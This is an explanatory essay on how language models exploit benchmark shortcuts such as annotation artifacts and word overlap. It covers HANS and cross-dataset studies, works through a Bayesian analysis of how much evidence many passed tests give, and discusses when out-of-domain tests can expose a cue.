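# Out-of-domain and cross-lingual tests as a check on benchmark shortcuts in language models

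## Shortcuts that raise a benchmark score, and why ordinary test sets miss them

A benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and the model's score is the share it gets right. Researchers usually treat the score as a measure of some ability, such as reading comprehension or legal reasoning. But a model with little of that ability may still get the right answers by using a shortcut, a rule that relies on a pattern in the benchmark itself, such as a word that happens to appear mostly in false statements. A common reply is that models are now tested on many datasets, subject areas and languages, and a shortcut tied to one of them should not work on the rest. The strength of this reply depends on what shortcuts look like and why ordinary test sets miss them.

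Researchers usually collect a pool of examples and split it at random into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which is used to score it. This is an in-distribution test because both sets come from the same source. It exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, since the test examples are new, but it misses a model that has learned some quirk of the whole pool, since the test set contains the same quirk.

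As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: use the shape, the position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network did very well on new pictures from the same source, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons around. It had learned to use position, and nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

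If two rules give different answers on a share ε of the items from a given source, their expected scores on any test from that source differ by at most ε. If ε is zero, no number of test items from that source will separate them. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a dataset with this property in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. Each training item shows two numbers and an answer y, and the numbers are always y − 2 and y + 2, in that order. "Add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second" both fit every item, so which one counts as the shortcut depends entirely on which rule the dataset's makers intended. The rules give different answers only when the second number is not 4 more than the first. For 17 and 5, for example, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. After training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from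 Meta, followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of such pairs and the second-number rule on 34.7%.

### Answering without the premise

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). One premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Given that premise, the hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" must be true, so its label is entailment. "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family" might be true, so its label is neutral. "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" conflicts with the premise, so its label is contradiction.

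Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI (2015) and in MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset that covers a wider range of genres. They saw a premise and wrote one new sentence, the hypothesis, for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) suspected that people who write thousands of such sentences fall into habits. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task cannot be done without the premise, so the classifier should have done no better than a program that always gives the most common label. That program scores 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MultiNLI, but the classifier scored 67.0% and 53.9%.

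Workers writing a contradiction often used "nobody", "no" or "never". For a neutral sentence they added a purpose or a cause, and for an entailment they replaced a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal"). Neutral hypotheses also tended to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues traced some of these patterns to the instructions, which included an example that turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Such patterns are called annotation artifacts, and a test that looks for them by hiding part of each item is called a partial-input baseline. Poliak and colleagues ran the same check on ten NLI datasets. On six of them, a model given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019).

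The classifier still got 52.3% on MultiNLI's second test set, which is drawn from genres absent from the training data. The change of genre did little to weaken the cue, presumably because the workers were following the same instructions.

None of this proves that NLI models that see the premise also use the cues. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into items that their classifier got right ("easy") and items that it got wrong ("hard"). The best of three models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. The artifacts therefore inflated its score, though 72.7% is still well above chance for three labels. They pointed out that removing the easy items is a poor fix. If every contradiction that contains "no" is deleted, "no" becomes a sign of the other two labels.

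Researchers often compare such cases to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve simple problems but was responding to involuntary cues from its handler. *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (Heinzerling, 2019, in The Gradient) applied the comparison to a test of argument comprehension with two options per question. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had scored 77% on the test. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving only the two candidate answers, BERT still scored 71%. After they made the words that hinted at the right answer equally common in right and wrong answers, BERT's score fell to chance.

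The problem extends well beyond NLI. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, took 19 benchmarks used for large language models and trained simple classifiers on surface features of the questions, mostly counts of words and word pairs. On nine of the benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the answers detectably better than chance. Some model families, including OpenAI's and Meta's, also did somewhat better on the items that the classifiers got right. This is at most suggestive evidence that the models use the same shortcuts, since those items may simply be easier.

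### Word overlap and the HANS test set

Some cues depend on both the premise and the hypothesis, so a classifier that sees only the hypothesis cannot find them. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this right by understanding the passive, or by answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", the word-overlap rule still gives "entailment", which is now wrong.

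McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted how often MultiNLI's training data would teach a model this rule. They found 2,158 examples that fit it and 261 that break it. They then built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, around three versions of the rule:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- Subsequence: it entails any unbroken stretch of itself. ("The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced".)
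- Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. ("If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept".)

The rule gives the right answer for half the pairs. Chance accuracy is also 50%, because there are only two labels, entailment and non-entailment.

After training on MultiNLI, BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% on examples where the three shortcut rules give the right answer, but only 16%, 4% and 16% where they give the wrong one. Scores this far below chance are stronger evidence of a shortcut than scores at chance would be, because guessing on a two-way choice would give about 50%, while reaching 4% takes a consistent wrong rule. The oddness of the test sentences does not explain the result, since crowd workers averaged 76%, with nearly equal accuracy on both kinds of example, and linguists scored 97%.

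McCoy and colleagues attributed the failures mostly to the training data. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to it, BERT scored 100% on HANS. Part of that gain came from learning the templates, because when they withheld some templates from training, BERT handled several of them but scored 0% on the passives. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts and training against them, reports two versions of BERT that score almost the same on the in-distribution test, MultiNLI, at 84.6% and 83.7%. On the HANS items where word overlap misleads, they score 9.5% and 54.3%, though these results vary widely between training runs.

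### Larger models

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger, newer models than BERT, the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, also rely on shortcuts. Their test collection, Shortcut Suite, combines HANS items with MultiNLI items that they altered, for example by adding "and green is not red" to the hypothesis. The table compares some of their results, from prompts without worked examples, with the 2019 figures for BERT.

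| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, rule right | Overlap rule wrong | Subsequence rule wrong | Constituent rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 96–100 | 42.2 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 49–58 | 96.2 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74.5 | 84–100 | 96.8 | 39.9 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, reasoning step by step | 79.0 | 49–94 | 99.1 | 58.2 | 71.6 |
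| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 96–97 | 100 | 73.5 | 80.0 |

(All figures are percentages; those for "rule right" give the range over the three rules.)

GPT-4 clearly no longer relied on the crudest of the three rules, but it still had some trouble with the other two. Llama 2 13B's results resembled BERT's. Mistral 7B did well on the half of HANS where the rules fail, largely because it rarely answered "entailment" at all, so scores on both halves have to be read together. Asking a model to reason in steps often helped, but it also lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy where the rules were right.

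Yuan and colleagues also concluded that larger models rely more on shortcuts. Their Llama 2 results support this when the prompt contains worked examples, with scores on the constituent items falling from 33.1% to 12.1% to 1.6% as model size increases. Without worked examples, the scores are 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9%, which show no steady decline. GPT-4's drop from 85.6% to 54.3% after the addition of statements such as "green is not red" is harder to interpret. The model answered "contradiction" more often, which is consistent with reliance on negation as a cue, but the strange padding may also just be distracting.

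Scale alone does not protect a model that is trained on the flawed data. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, both released in 2024, on a small part of MultiNLI. Both scored 92% to 93% on MultiNLI. On the half of HANS where the rules fail, they scored 39.2% and 45.1%, which is better than BERT but below the 50% expected from random guessing.

For current models the most informative experiment is that of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, who deleted every noun from the test items and gave what was left to eight large models. Their measure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

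R = 100 × (score without nouns − chance) / (normal score − chance)

On MultiNLI, the seven models that answer directly kept 36% to 70%, which is high for sentences with no nouns. On ANLI, they kept 14% to 29%. ANLI's annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled a strong model, and *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reported that hypothesis-only models do poorly on the dataset. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasons before it answers, kept about the same on both (43% on MultiNLI and 38% on ANLI), but it was tested on only 400 items per dataset.

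The models might have memorized MultiNLI, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also prepared new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some imitated MultiNLI's style and others avoided its known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their score on the imitations. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the items that avoided the cues. The set is small and only one person checked most items, but each result held in every model tested, and memorization cannot explain that.

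With the new items intact, the same models scored 93% to 98% on the cue-free ones, so they can do the inference. But they can also exploit the cue, and a MultiNLI score does not distinguish between the two.

### Four things that go by the name of heuristic

People who say a model "just uses heuristics" may mean any of four things, only some of which are specific to a particular benchmark.

Recalling a test item is the narrowest way to raise a benchmark score. The training data contained the question or a copy of it (contamination), and the model reproduces the answer, like the student in Geirhos and colleagues' paper who memorizes the history book. Recall is benchmark-specific, but it is not strictly a shortcut, because it gives the model no rule for items that were not in its training data.

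A benchmark-specific shortcut, in the strict sense, relies on a dataset artifact, such as the word "never" being a sign of contradiction. The shortcut works on new items as long as they come from the same process.

Skill at a test format can raise scores on many benchmarks, but only on those that share the format. Hundreds of benchmarks are multiple-choice, and a good exam-taker can often rule out implausible options, or guess the question from the answers, whatever the subject. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, has three strong models answer each item with the question removed. Items that models can answer from the options alone are much easier for them in the full test, while the items that the toolkit flags as having shortcuts are, if anything, slightly harder. Models can also succeed on partial input because they know the subject. On yes/no questions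 about biomedical papers, the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the papers, most likely because they knew the facts.

Some rules of thumb work on many datasets, and word overlap is closer to these than its reputation suggests. Sentences that repeat each other's words often do agree. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the rest. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), a new dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap scored 57% on the three labels before the makers filtered the items, and 40% on the hard set they kept. The rule is therefore not specific to one benchmark. It failed reliably only on artificial sentences about judges and actors, so a model that relied on it could keep part of its score when tested on another ordinary dataset.

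## The argument from many different tests

Relying on word overlap helped BERT on MultiNLI but hurt it on HANS. Cases like this suggest that shortcuts can be ruled out by giving a model many tests that have little in common and checking whether it still does well. This argument has four premises.

1. A shortcut fails on a test that lacks the regularity it uses.
2. The tests differ in their regularities.
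3. The test items are new to the model.
4. The model passes the tests.

It follows that, with each test the model passes, a shortcut becomes a less likely explanation of its scores.

In premise 1, a model "fails" a test if it does worse than a model with the ability would, even if it doesn't do terribly. For example, a model whose only rule is that "never" signals contradiction has to guess when no hypothesis contains the word, but guessing still gets about a third of three-label items right.

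Premise 3 is needed because a model that has memorised the test answers can pass without using any regularity. The premise must also cover training on other items from the same source. If developers tune a model on each benchmark's training set before testing it on that benchmark, the model can learn a new shortcut each time and pass every test without having a single rule that works on two of them. This was normal practice when BERT was in common use. Developers now usually run one fixed model on all the tests, which suits the argument better, as long as the model's training data did not include the benchmarks' training sets.

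### Solving the dataset or solving the task

Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind made an early case for testing across datasets in *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019). They complained that researchers rarely evaluated on all the datasets available for exactly the same task, and so overestimated how far they had solved it. They wanted to know whether models were "solving the dataset" or "solving the task".

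They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of almost 90,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a stretch of the passage. Then they tested it, with no further training, on four other question-answering datasets. TriviaQA pairs questions written by trivia enthusiasts with web pages that were found afterwards. In QuAC, a student questions a teacher about an article. The questions in QA-SRL are about the roles of people and things in a single sentence, and those in QA-ZRE are about facts to be extracted from text. The table gives F1 scores, which allow partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one. Its second row comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained BERT on all of these datasets and two NLI datasets together.

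| BERT's training | SQuAD | TriviaQA | QuAC | QA-SRL | QA-ZRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 86.5 | 35.6 | 56.2 | 77.5 | 55.3 |
| All datasets together | 85.4 | 72.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | 88.2 |

Yogatama and colleagues concluded from the first row that their models were overfitting to the quirks of particular datasets. ELMo, an older type of network, showed the same pattern, scoring 81.8 on SQuAD and 32.9 on TriviaQA.

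In the second row, even a BERT that had trained on QuAC reached only 60.0 on it, so most of the fall from 86.5 to 56.2 probably reflects how hard QuAC was for BERT rather than a trick that worked only on SQuAD. TriviaQA supports the paper's argument better, because the extra training doubled the score there. The SQuAD-trained model was missing something that BERT could learn, but we can't tell from these figures whether that was a reading skill or TriviaQA's own quirks, because the second BERT had training data from every source on which it was tested.

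The paper also proposes a measure of how quickly a model picks up a new dataset. The model predicts each answer after training only on the items before it, and the measure adds up how surprising the correct answers were, in bits:

codelength = log₂(number of possible answers) − Σ log₂ p(answer i | question i, training on items 1 to i − 1), with the sum running from the second item to the last

In practice, the researchers retrained the model after every 10,000 SQuAD items, not after each one. A model that needs few examples gets a short codelength. BERT's codelength for SQuAD was 102.4 kilobits. A BERT that had already trained on the other datasets had a codelength of 31.7 kilobits, and it scored 62.9 on SQuAD before training on any SQuAD questions. After full training, the two models' F1 scores were almost the same, at 86.5 and 87.1. These ordinary test scores therefore didn't show the large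 difference in how well prepared the models were for a new dataset. The researchers pointed out that some of this difference arose simply because the second model had already learned the format of a question-answering task.

In this paper the argument runs mostly in reverse. Premise 4 was false for the models of 2019, and their failures on other datasets were the evidence that they had learned SQuAD rather than question answering. Yogatama and colleagues did not consider the understanding of several languages, but named it as a further skill.

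### The pupil who has learned the text by heart

Reto Gubelmann, a philosopher then at the University of St. Gallen, offers a version that argues from success to ability. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* (Gubelmann, 2022) starts from Wittgenstein's question of how a teacher can tell that a pupil has learned to read. The teacher listens to the pupil read a variety of texts that the pupil is unlikely to have memorized and could not read by using a simple heuristic. The teacher can judge this without knowing what happens inside the pupil's head. This argument is very nearly premises 1 to 4, with texts in place of benchmarks.

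Gubelmann asks for flexibility across tasks as well as texts, because understanding a language takes more than reading aloud. He imagines a program that translates Chinese into English as well as a person does, but produces gibberish in the other direction and cannot answer simple questions about a Chinese text. We would not say that it understands Chinese. He allows that a human translator might also need some practice before she could answer questions well. But if she still could not do it after substantial training, we might start to suspect that her translations relied on shallow heuristics or an enormous feat of memory.

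His evidence is weaker than the test he describes. He relies mainly on GLUE, a collection of English tasks that includes judging grammar, sentiment, paraphrase and inference, and whose makers aimed for diversity of tasks, subject areas and text sources. By December 2022, models based on BERT had reached 91.3 on GLUE, against 87.1 for people. But researchers had tuned these models on each task's own training data, which lets a model learn a separate shortcut for each test. One of GLUE's tasks is MultiNLI, where BERT did well while relying on word overlap, and the diversity of GLUE's tasks did not expose this reliance.

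He does cite one test that its makers redesigned to defeat a shortcut. The second version of SQuAD added 50,000 questions that look answerable from the passage but are not, so a model can no longer simply pick the sentence that shares the most words with the question. A strong earlier system scored 86% on the old version and 66% on the new one. BERT-based models later reached 93%, above the human 89.4%. This result is better evidence than the GLUE average, though here too the models had trained on the new kind of question.

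Gubelmann discussed other languages only through translation, which he treated as one more task that a competent speaker should manage. He did not use out-of-domain or cross-lingual tests to check whether English scores come from shortcuts. He also did not conclude that the models of 2022 understood language, because they made mistakes that no competent speaker would make. BERT, for instance, completed "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with almost the same words. He thought the models' difficulty in switching between tasks was an even stronger reason not to draw that conclusion, but he expected later models to overcome both problems.

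The philosophy paper *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls the reverse inference the Robustness Strategy. In its example, a student does well on a tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on tests from other instructors, so the tutor reasonably looks for an explanation of the good scores other than skill at arithmetic. Critics have used the same reasoning to dispute claims that language models have a theory of mind (a grasp of what other people believe and want), pointing out that small changes to the questions disrupt the models' answers. The paper accepts that the strategy can in principle show something about which cognitive capacities a model has.

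Success with the other instructors would be good news about the student, unless they had all copied their questions from the same textbook.

*Line Goes Up?* (2025) goes further, arguing that benchmark scores are highly unsuitable for measuring competence that generalises, partly because of limits inherent in benchmarking. The paper recommends adversarial items, which researchers design to make a model fail, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It concludes that language models lacked robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. That conclusion is based on models from early 2025 and before, which current models have long overtaken, but the point about method does not depend on it. Adversarial items are still tests, and HANS is a collection of them. Recommending them implies that accumulating ready-made benchmarks is not enough to make premise 2 true, and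 that somebody has to work out which regularity to remove. Interpretability departs further from benchmarking because it does not use scores at all.

### What five passes are worth

How much the argument proves depends on how differently able models and shortcut models would do. Take two hypotheses about a model, that it has the ability and that it uses a shortcut, and suppose for the sake of illustration that an able model passes any given test with probability 0.9 and a shortcut model with probability 0.3. By Bayes' theorem, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of ability by

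0.9 / 0.3 = 3

If the results are independent once we know which kind of model it is, we can multiply the factors. Five passes then multiply the odds in favour of ability by 3⁵ = 243. Someone who began with even odds would end up 99.6% sure of ability, and someone who began at 10 to 1 against would end up at about 24 to 1 in favour.

With these numbers, a failure counts for more than a pass. An able model fails with probability 0.1 and a shortcut model with probability 0.7, so each failure multiplies the odds that the model is able by 1/7. If the same model also failed three tests that nobody reported, the true ratio would be 243/343, which slightly favours the shortcut. Premise 4 is therefore a claim about all the tests that anyone ran, not only those in the announcement.

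### A shortcut that works on every test

The figure of 243 depends heavily on independence. Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that, if the model uses a shortcut, the shortcut is one that works on all the tests, so that the model passes each of them as often as an able model would. There is a 0.8 chance that it has no such luck and passes each with probability 0.3, as before. Then for n tests:

P(n passes | ability) = 0.9ⁿ

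P(n passes | shortcut) = 0.2 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ

Dividing the first by the second, and cancelling 0.9ⁿ, gives

ratio = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1/3)ⁿ)

For five tests this is 1 / (0.2 + 0.0033), or about 4.9. As n grows, the term with (1/3)ⁿ shrinks towards zero but the 0.2 stays fixed, so the ratio approaches 1 / 0.2 = 5 and never exceeds it. If the chance of a shared shortcut is q instead of 0.2, the cap is 1/q. No number of such tests can give a ratio above 243 unless q is below 1/243, or about 0.4%.

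The person who began with even odds can now never be more than 83% sure that the model isn't using a shortcut, and the one who began at 10 to 1 against will still think a shortcut more likely after a thousand passes. More tests do not remove this limit because the 0.2 is the probability of a single fact about the whole collection, not a separate risk for each test.

Examining the tests one at a time would not reveal the problem. In this set-up, a shortcut model passes any single test with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Using that figure and treating five results as independent would give a ratio of (0.9 / 0.42)⁵, or about 45 to 1, when the correct ratio is 4.9 to 1.

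This case casts doubt on premise 2. Premise 1 still holds, because the shared shortcut would fail on a test that lacked its regularity, but the collection contains no such test. Premise 3 can produce a cap in the same way if the training data might have contained all the tests. The 0.2 here is an invented number, and how often real datasets reward the same shortcut is an empirical question.

The cap also suggests that the next test should lack the shared regularity. After five passes, the shared shortcut accounts for 98% of the shortcut hypothesis's remaining probability. Passing a sixth test of the same kind would raise the ratio only from 4.92 to 4.97. Passing a test without the shared regularity, which a model using either kind of shortcut would pass with probability 0.3, would raise it to 14.8, more than any number of tests of the same kind could.

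The ceiling is exactly 5 only if the shared shortcut passes tests as often as the ability does. The next table keeps the 0.2 chance of a shared shortcut and varies how often that shortcut passes a test. Each entry is the ratio in favour of ability when the model has passed every test.

| Tests passed | No shared shortcut | Shared, passes 80% | Shared, passes 90% | Shared, passes 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
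| 1 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 27 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 16.2 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 52.7 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

If a shortcut performs even slightly worse than the ability, more tests will keep adding evidence about which one a model is using, though slowly. This helps the argument, because a crude rule will rarely match a competent reader on everything.

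In the last column, the ratio rises at first, then falls, and from the sixteenth test on it favours the shortcut. An able model should fail about one test in ten, so the shortcut becomes the better explanation for a long unbroken run of passes. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect for archaeological finds, legal evidence and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime. They found that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure (a fault that affects all the observations at once) makes high confidence very hard to reach. Some analyses of the prime-number tests had ignored such faults and understated the error rate by a factor of as much as 2⁸⁰. A strong language model may pass far more than nine tests in ten, so the last column is not a reason to distrust every model with perfect scores. As in the paper's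 examples, though, unanimous results cannot rule out a fault that would itself produce unanimous results.

### When variety helps

Philosophers of science call the idea behind premise 2 the variety-of-evidence thesis. According to this thesis, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than evidence of a single kind, other things being equal. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (2001), Hartmann and Bovens modelled it with measuring instruments that may be unreliable. The chapter *Confirmation* in their 2003 book on Bayesian epistemology shows that the thesis is false on some plausible readings.

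A small example shows how it can fail. Suppose an instrument works with probability 0.2, in which case it always reports the truth. Otherwise it answers at random, and says "yes" a quarter of the time whatever the facts are. If one instrument says "yes" twice, the probabilities are:

- if the hypothesis is true, 0.2 + 0.8 × (1/4)² = 0.25
- if it is false, 0.8 × (1/4)² = 0.05

That is 5 to 1 in favour. If two separate instruments give one "yes" each, the probability of that result is (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/4)² = 0.16 if the hypothesis is true and (0.8 × 1/4)² = 0.04 if it is false, which is only 4 to 1. Repeating the test on one instrument gives stronger evidence here because an instrument that answers at random seldom gives "yes" twice in a row, so a repeated "yes" is a sign that the instrument works.

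Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected to treating an unreliable source as random, since it may instead be consistently biased in one direction. Suppose a quarter of the broken instruments in the example always read "yes" and the rest always read "no". Repeating a reading on the same instrument then leaves the ratio at 2 to 1, however often one does it. Two separate instruments still give 4 to 1, so the more varied evidence is stronger in this case.

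Shortcuts are much more like Claveau's biased instruments than his random ones. BERT applied the same wrong rule to nearly every HANS item, and testing it on more items of the kind on which that rule works would only have produced the same misleadingly high score. The thesis's failure for random instruments therefore does little to weaken the argument from many tests.

Other failures of the variety-of-evidence thesis may be relevant to benchmarks. When Claveau allowed sources to be partly independent, as benchmarks surely usually are, more independence did not always bring stronger confirmation. That result depends on how one measures partial independence, and philosophers still dispute it. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, a later paper in Synthese, reports that the thesis can fail no matter how likely the sources are to be unreliable.

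Osimani and Landes (2023), in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, pointed out that in both of the older models an unreliable instrument gives no relevant information, and built a model that treats reliability and unreliability differently. Their model seems closer to the facts about benchmarks on this point, because a dataset with artifacts can still provide evidence. SNLI has many artifacts, but a model given only the hypothesis gets about two thirds of the examples right, so a score above 90% is still some evidence that a model uses the premise.

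The Synthese paper also distinguishes two ways to vary evidence. Tests can examine different aspects of a hypothesis, or their reliability can be independent, so that a flaw in one is no sign of a flaw in another. GLUE offers the first kind of variety, since judging grammar and judging inference are different parts of knowing English. Yogatama and colleagues attempted the second by keeping the task the same and changing where the questions came from. Independent reliability matters most for detecting a shortcut, because ten tasks add little if the same cue reveals the answers to all of them. Two datasets for a single task can be enough to expose a cue that only one of them contains.

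## Which changes of data can expose a shortcut

A second dataset exposes a cue only if the cue works less well there, and a small decline is not enough. Suppose a task has two equally common answers. One feature of the text reflects the ability under test and points to the right answer 80% of the time in every domain. A cue points to the right answer 95% of the time in the training domain. In that domain, a sound model that follows the feature scores 80%, and a shortcut model that follows the cue scores 95%.

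If the cue still works 90% of the time in a new domain, the shortcut model scores 90% and the sound model scores 80%. Researchers who used this out-of-domain test to choose between the two would choose the wrong one. The sound model scores higher only when the cue works less than 80% of the time.

| How often the cue is right in the new domain | Shortcut model | Sound model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
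| 95% | 95 | 80 | Shortcut model ahead, with no drop |
| 90% | 90 | 80 | Shortcut model ahead, after a small drop |
| 80% | 80 | 80 | Tie |
| 50% | 50 | 80 | Sound model ahead |
| 10% | 10 | 80 | Shortcut model far below chance |

Premise 1, that a shortcut fails on a test that lacks its regularity, is safe to assume when the cue's reliability falls to 50% or lower. But a domain where the cue works 90% of the time still has most of the regularity, and a researcher couldn't tell this from the domain's subject matter.

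Ordinary training pushes a model towards the cue. When the two disagree, the cue favours its answer at odds of 19 to 1, while the feature favours the other answer at only 4 to 1. If their mistakes are independent, even a model that weighed both perfectly would follow the cue every time they disagreed.

Comparing drops instead of scores would distinguish the two models here, since the shortcut model loses five points in the 90% domain and the sound model loses none. Drops are harder to interpret in real domains, which also differ in difficulty. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on systems that detect faked speech, points out that a change of domain lowers the performance of almost any model, including one that learned the right features. According to the paper, diagnosing a shortcut requires changing the suspected cue while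 keeping the real features the same.

A researcher who already suspects a particular cue may not need a new domain. In the training domain, the cue points to the wrong label on 5% of items, which is about 100 items in a random test set of 2,000. The shortcut model gets none of those right, and the sound model gets 80% of them right. *UNMASK* screens for shortcuts in this way. It takes the items where a cue is present but the correct label is not the one that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier predicts the usual label more often than it does when the cue is absent. Out-of-domain tests are more useful for cues that nobody has thought of, but nobody knows how reliable those cues are in the new domain.

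### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data often rise together, which seems to suggest that shortcuts seldom matter. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on image tasks, varying their design, training time and amount of data. They tested each model on data from its training source and on shifted data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted them against each other, the models lay close to a straight line. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the line explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on four other image sets. Earlier researchers had seen a similar pattern in text when they rebuilt the test set of SQuAD.

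The worked example produces such a line even though every gain in it comes from the shortcut. Suppose models differ only in the share w of items on which they follow the cue instead of the feature, and let q be the cue's reliability in the new domain. Then:

accuracy in the training domain = 0.80 + 0.15w

accuracy in the new domain = 0.80 + (q − 0.80)w

When q is 0.90, each extra point in the training domain raises the score in the new domain by two thirds of a point. When q is 0.80, the line is flat, and when q is 0.50, each extra point lowers that score by two points. An upward line may therefore mean only that the cue still works in the new domain.

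This may also explain a puzzling earlier result. Researchers had designed many training methods to help models cope with new domains, partly by discouraging them from using unstable cues. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven collections of data, each covering several domains, and found that ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, did as well as the best of them. If the shifts between domains had made the cues fail, ordinary training should have done worse than these methods.

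Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argued that most domain generalization benchmarks don't test what their makers intended. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift in the data to reveal a model's reliance on a cue. They showed that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (a strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on the original data and on the new data) disappears. A forerunner, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, stated one such condition more simply: in the new data, the cue's correlation with the label must reverse, or the cue must become sufficiently weak relative to the noise. Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommended looking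 for natural events that break a correlation, such as a pandemic.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives an example from chest X-rays. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs used chest tubes as a cue, although doctors insert them only after the diagnosis. Testing the model on X-rays from a second hospital would not expose this shortcut if that hospital also X-rays most patients after treatment, because the tube would still be a good cue and the model would keep its score. Testing it on patients without a tube would reveal the fault, and these are the patients who most need the diagnosis. The article adds that the team also found such unstable cues in text, in a collection of two million comments from news sites.

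ColoredMNIST, a toy dataset of handwritten digits whose colour usually goes with one label, shows the effect of reversing a cue. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports results for three domains. Colour goes with the label at strengths of 90% and 80% in two of them, and the relationship is reversed in the third. Standard methods did well in the first two domains and poorly in the reversed one. Adding a fourth domain with a weaker link of 70% in the usual direction still left performance in the worst domain far behind the median, while adding one with a reversed link brought the two much closer together. Both tests used four domains, so the difference came from the direction of the cue rather than the number of domains.

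An upward line is a warning sign about a benchmark, though, and doesn't prove a fault. One reason is that the line depends on which models are compared. Suppose every model in the pool uses the cue, but some detect it on only half the items and guess on the rest. If the cue works 95% of the time in the training domain and 70% in the new one, the models that always detect it score 95% and 70%, while the others score 72.5% and 60%. Accuracy still rises together, even though a sound model would score 80% in the new domain and beat them all. The test can expose the shortcut, but this pool has no sound model to compare the others with.

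Errors in the training labels also matter. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), models that were more accurate on ColoredMNIST were also more accurate on a version with a weaker colour cue when few labels were wrong, but less accurate on it when many were. In similar experiments with satellite images, the reversal disappeared when the researchers stopped training before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

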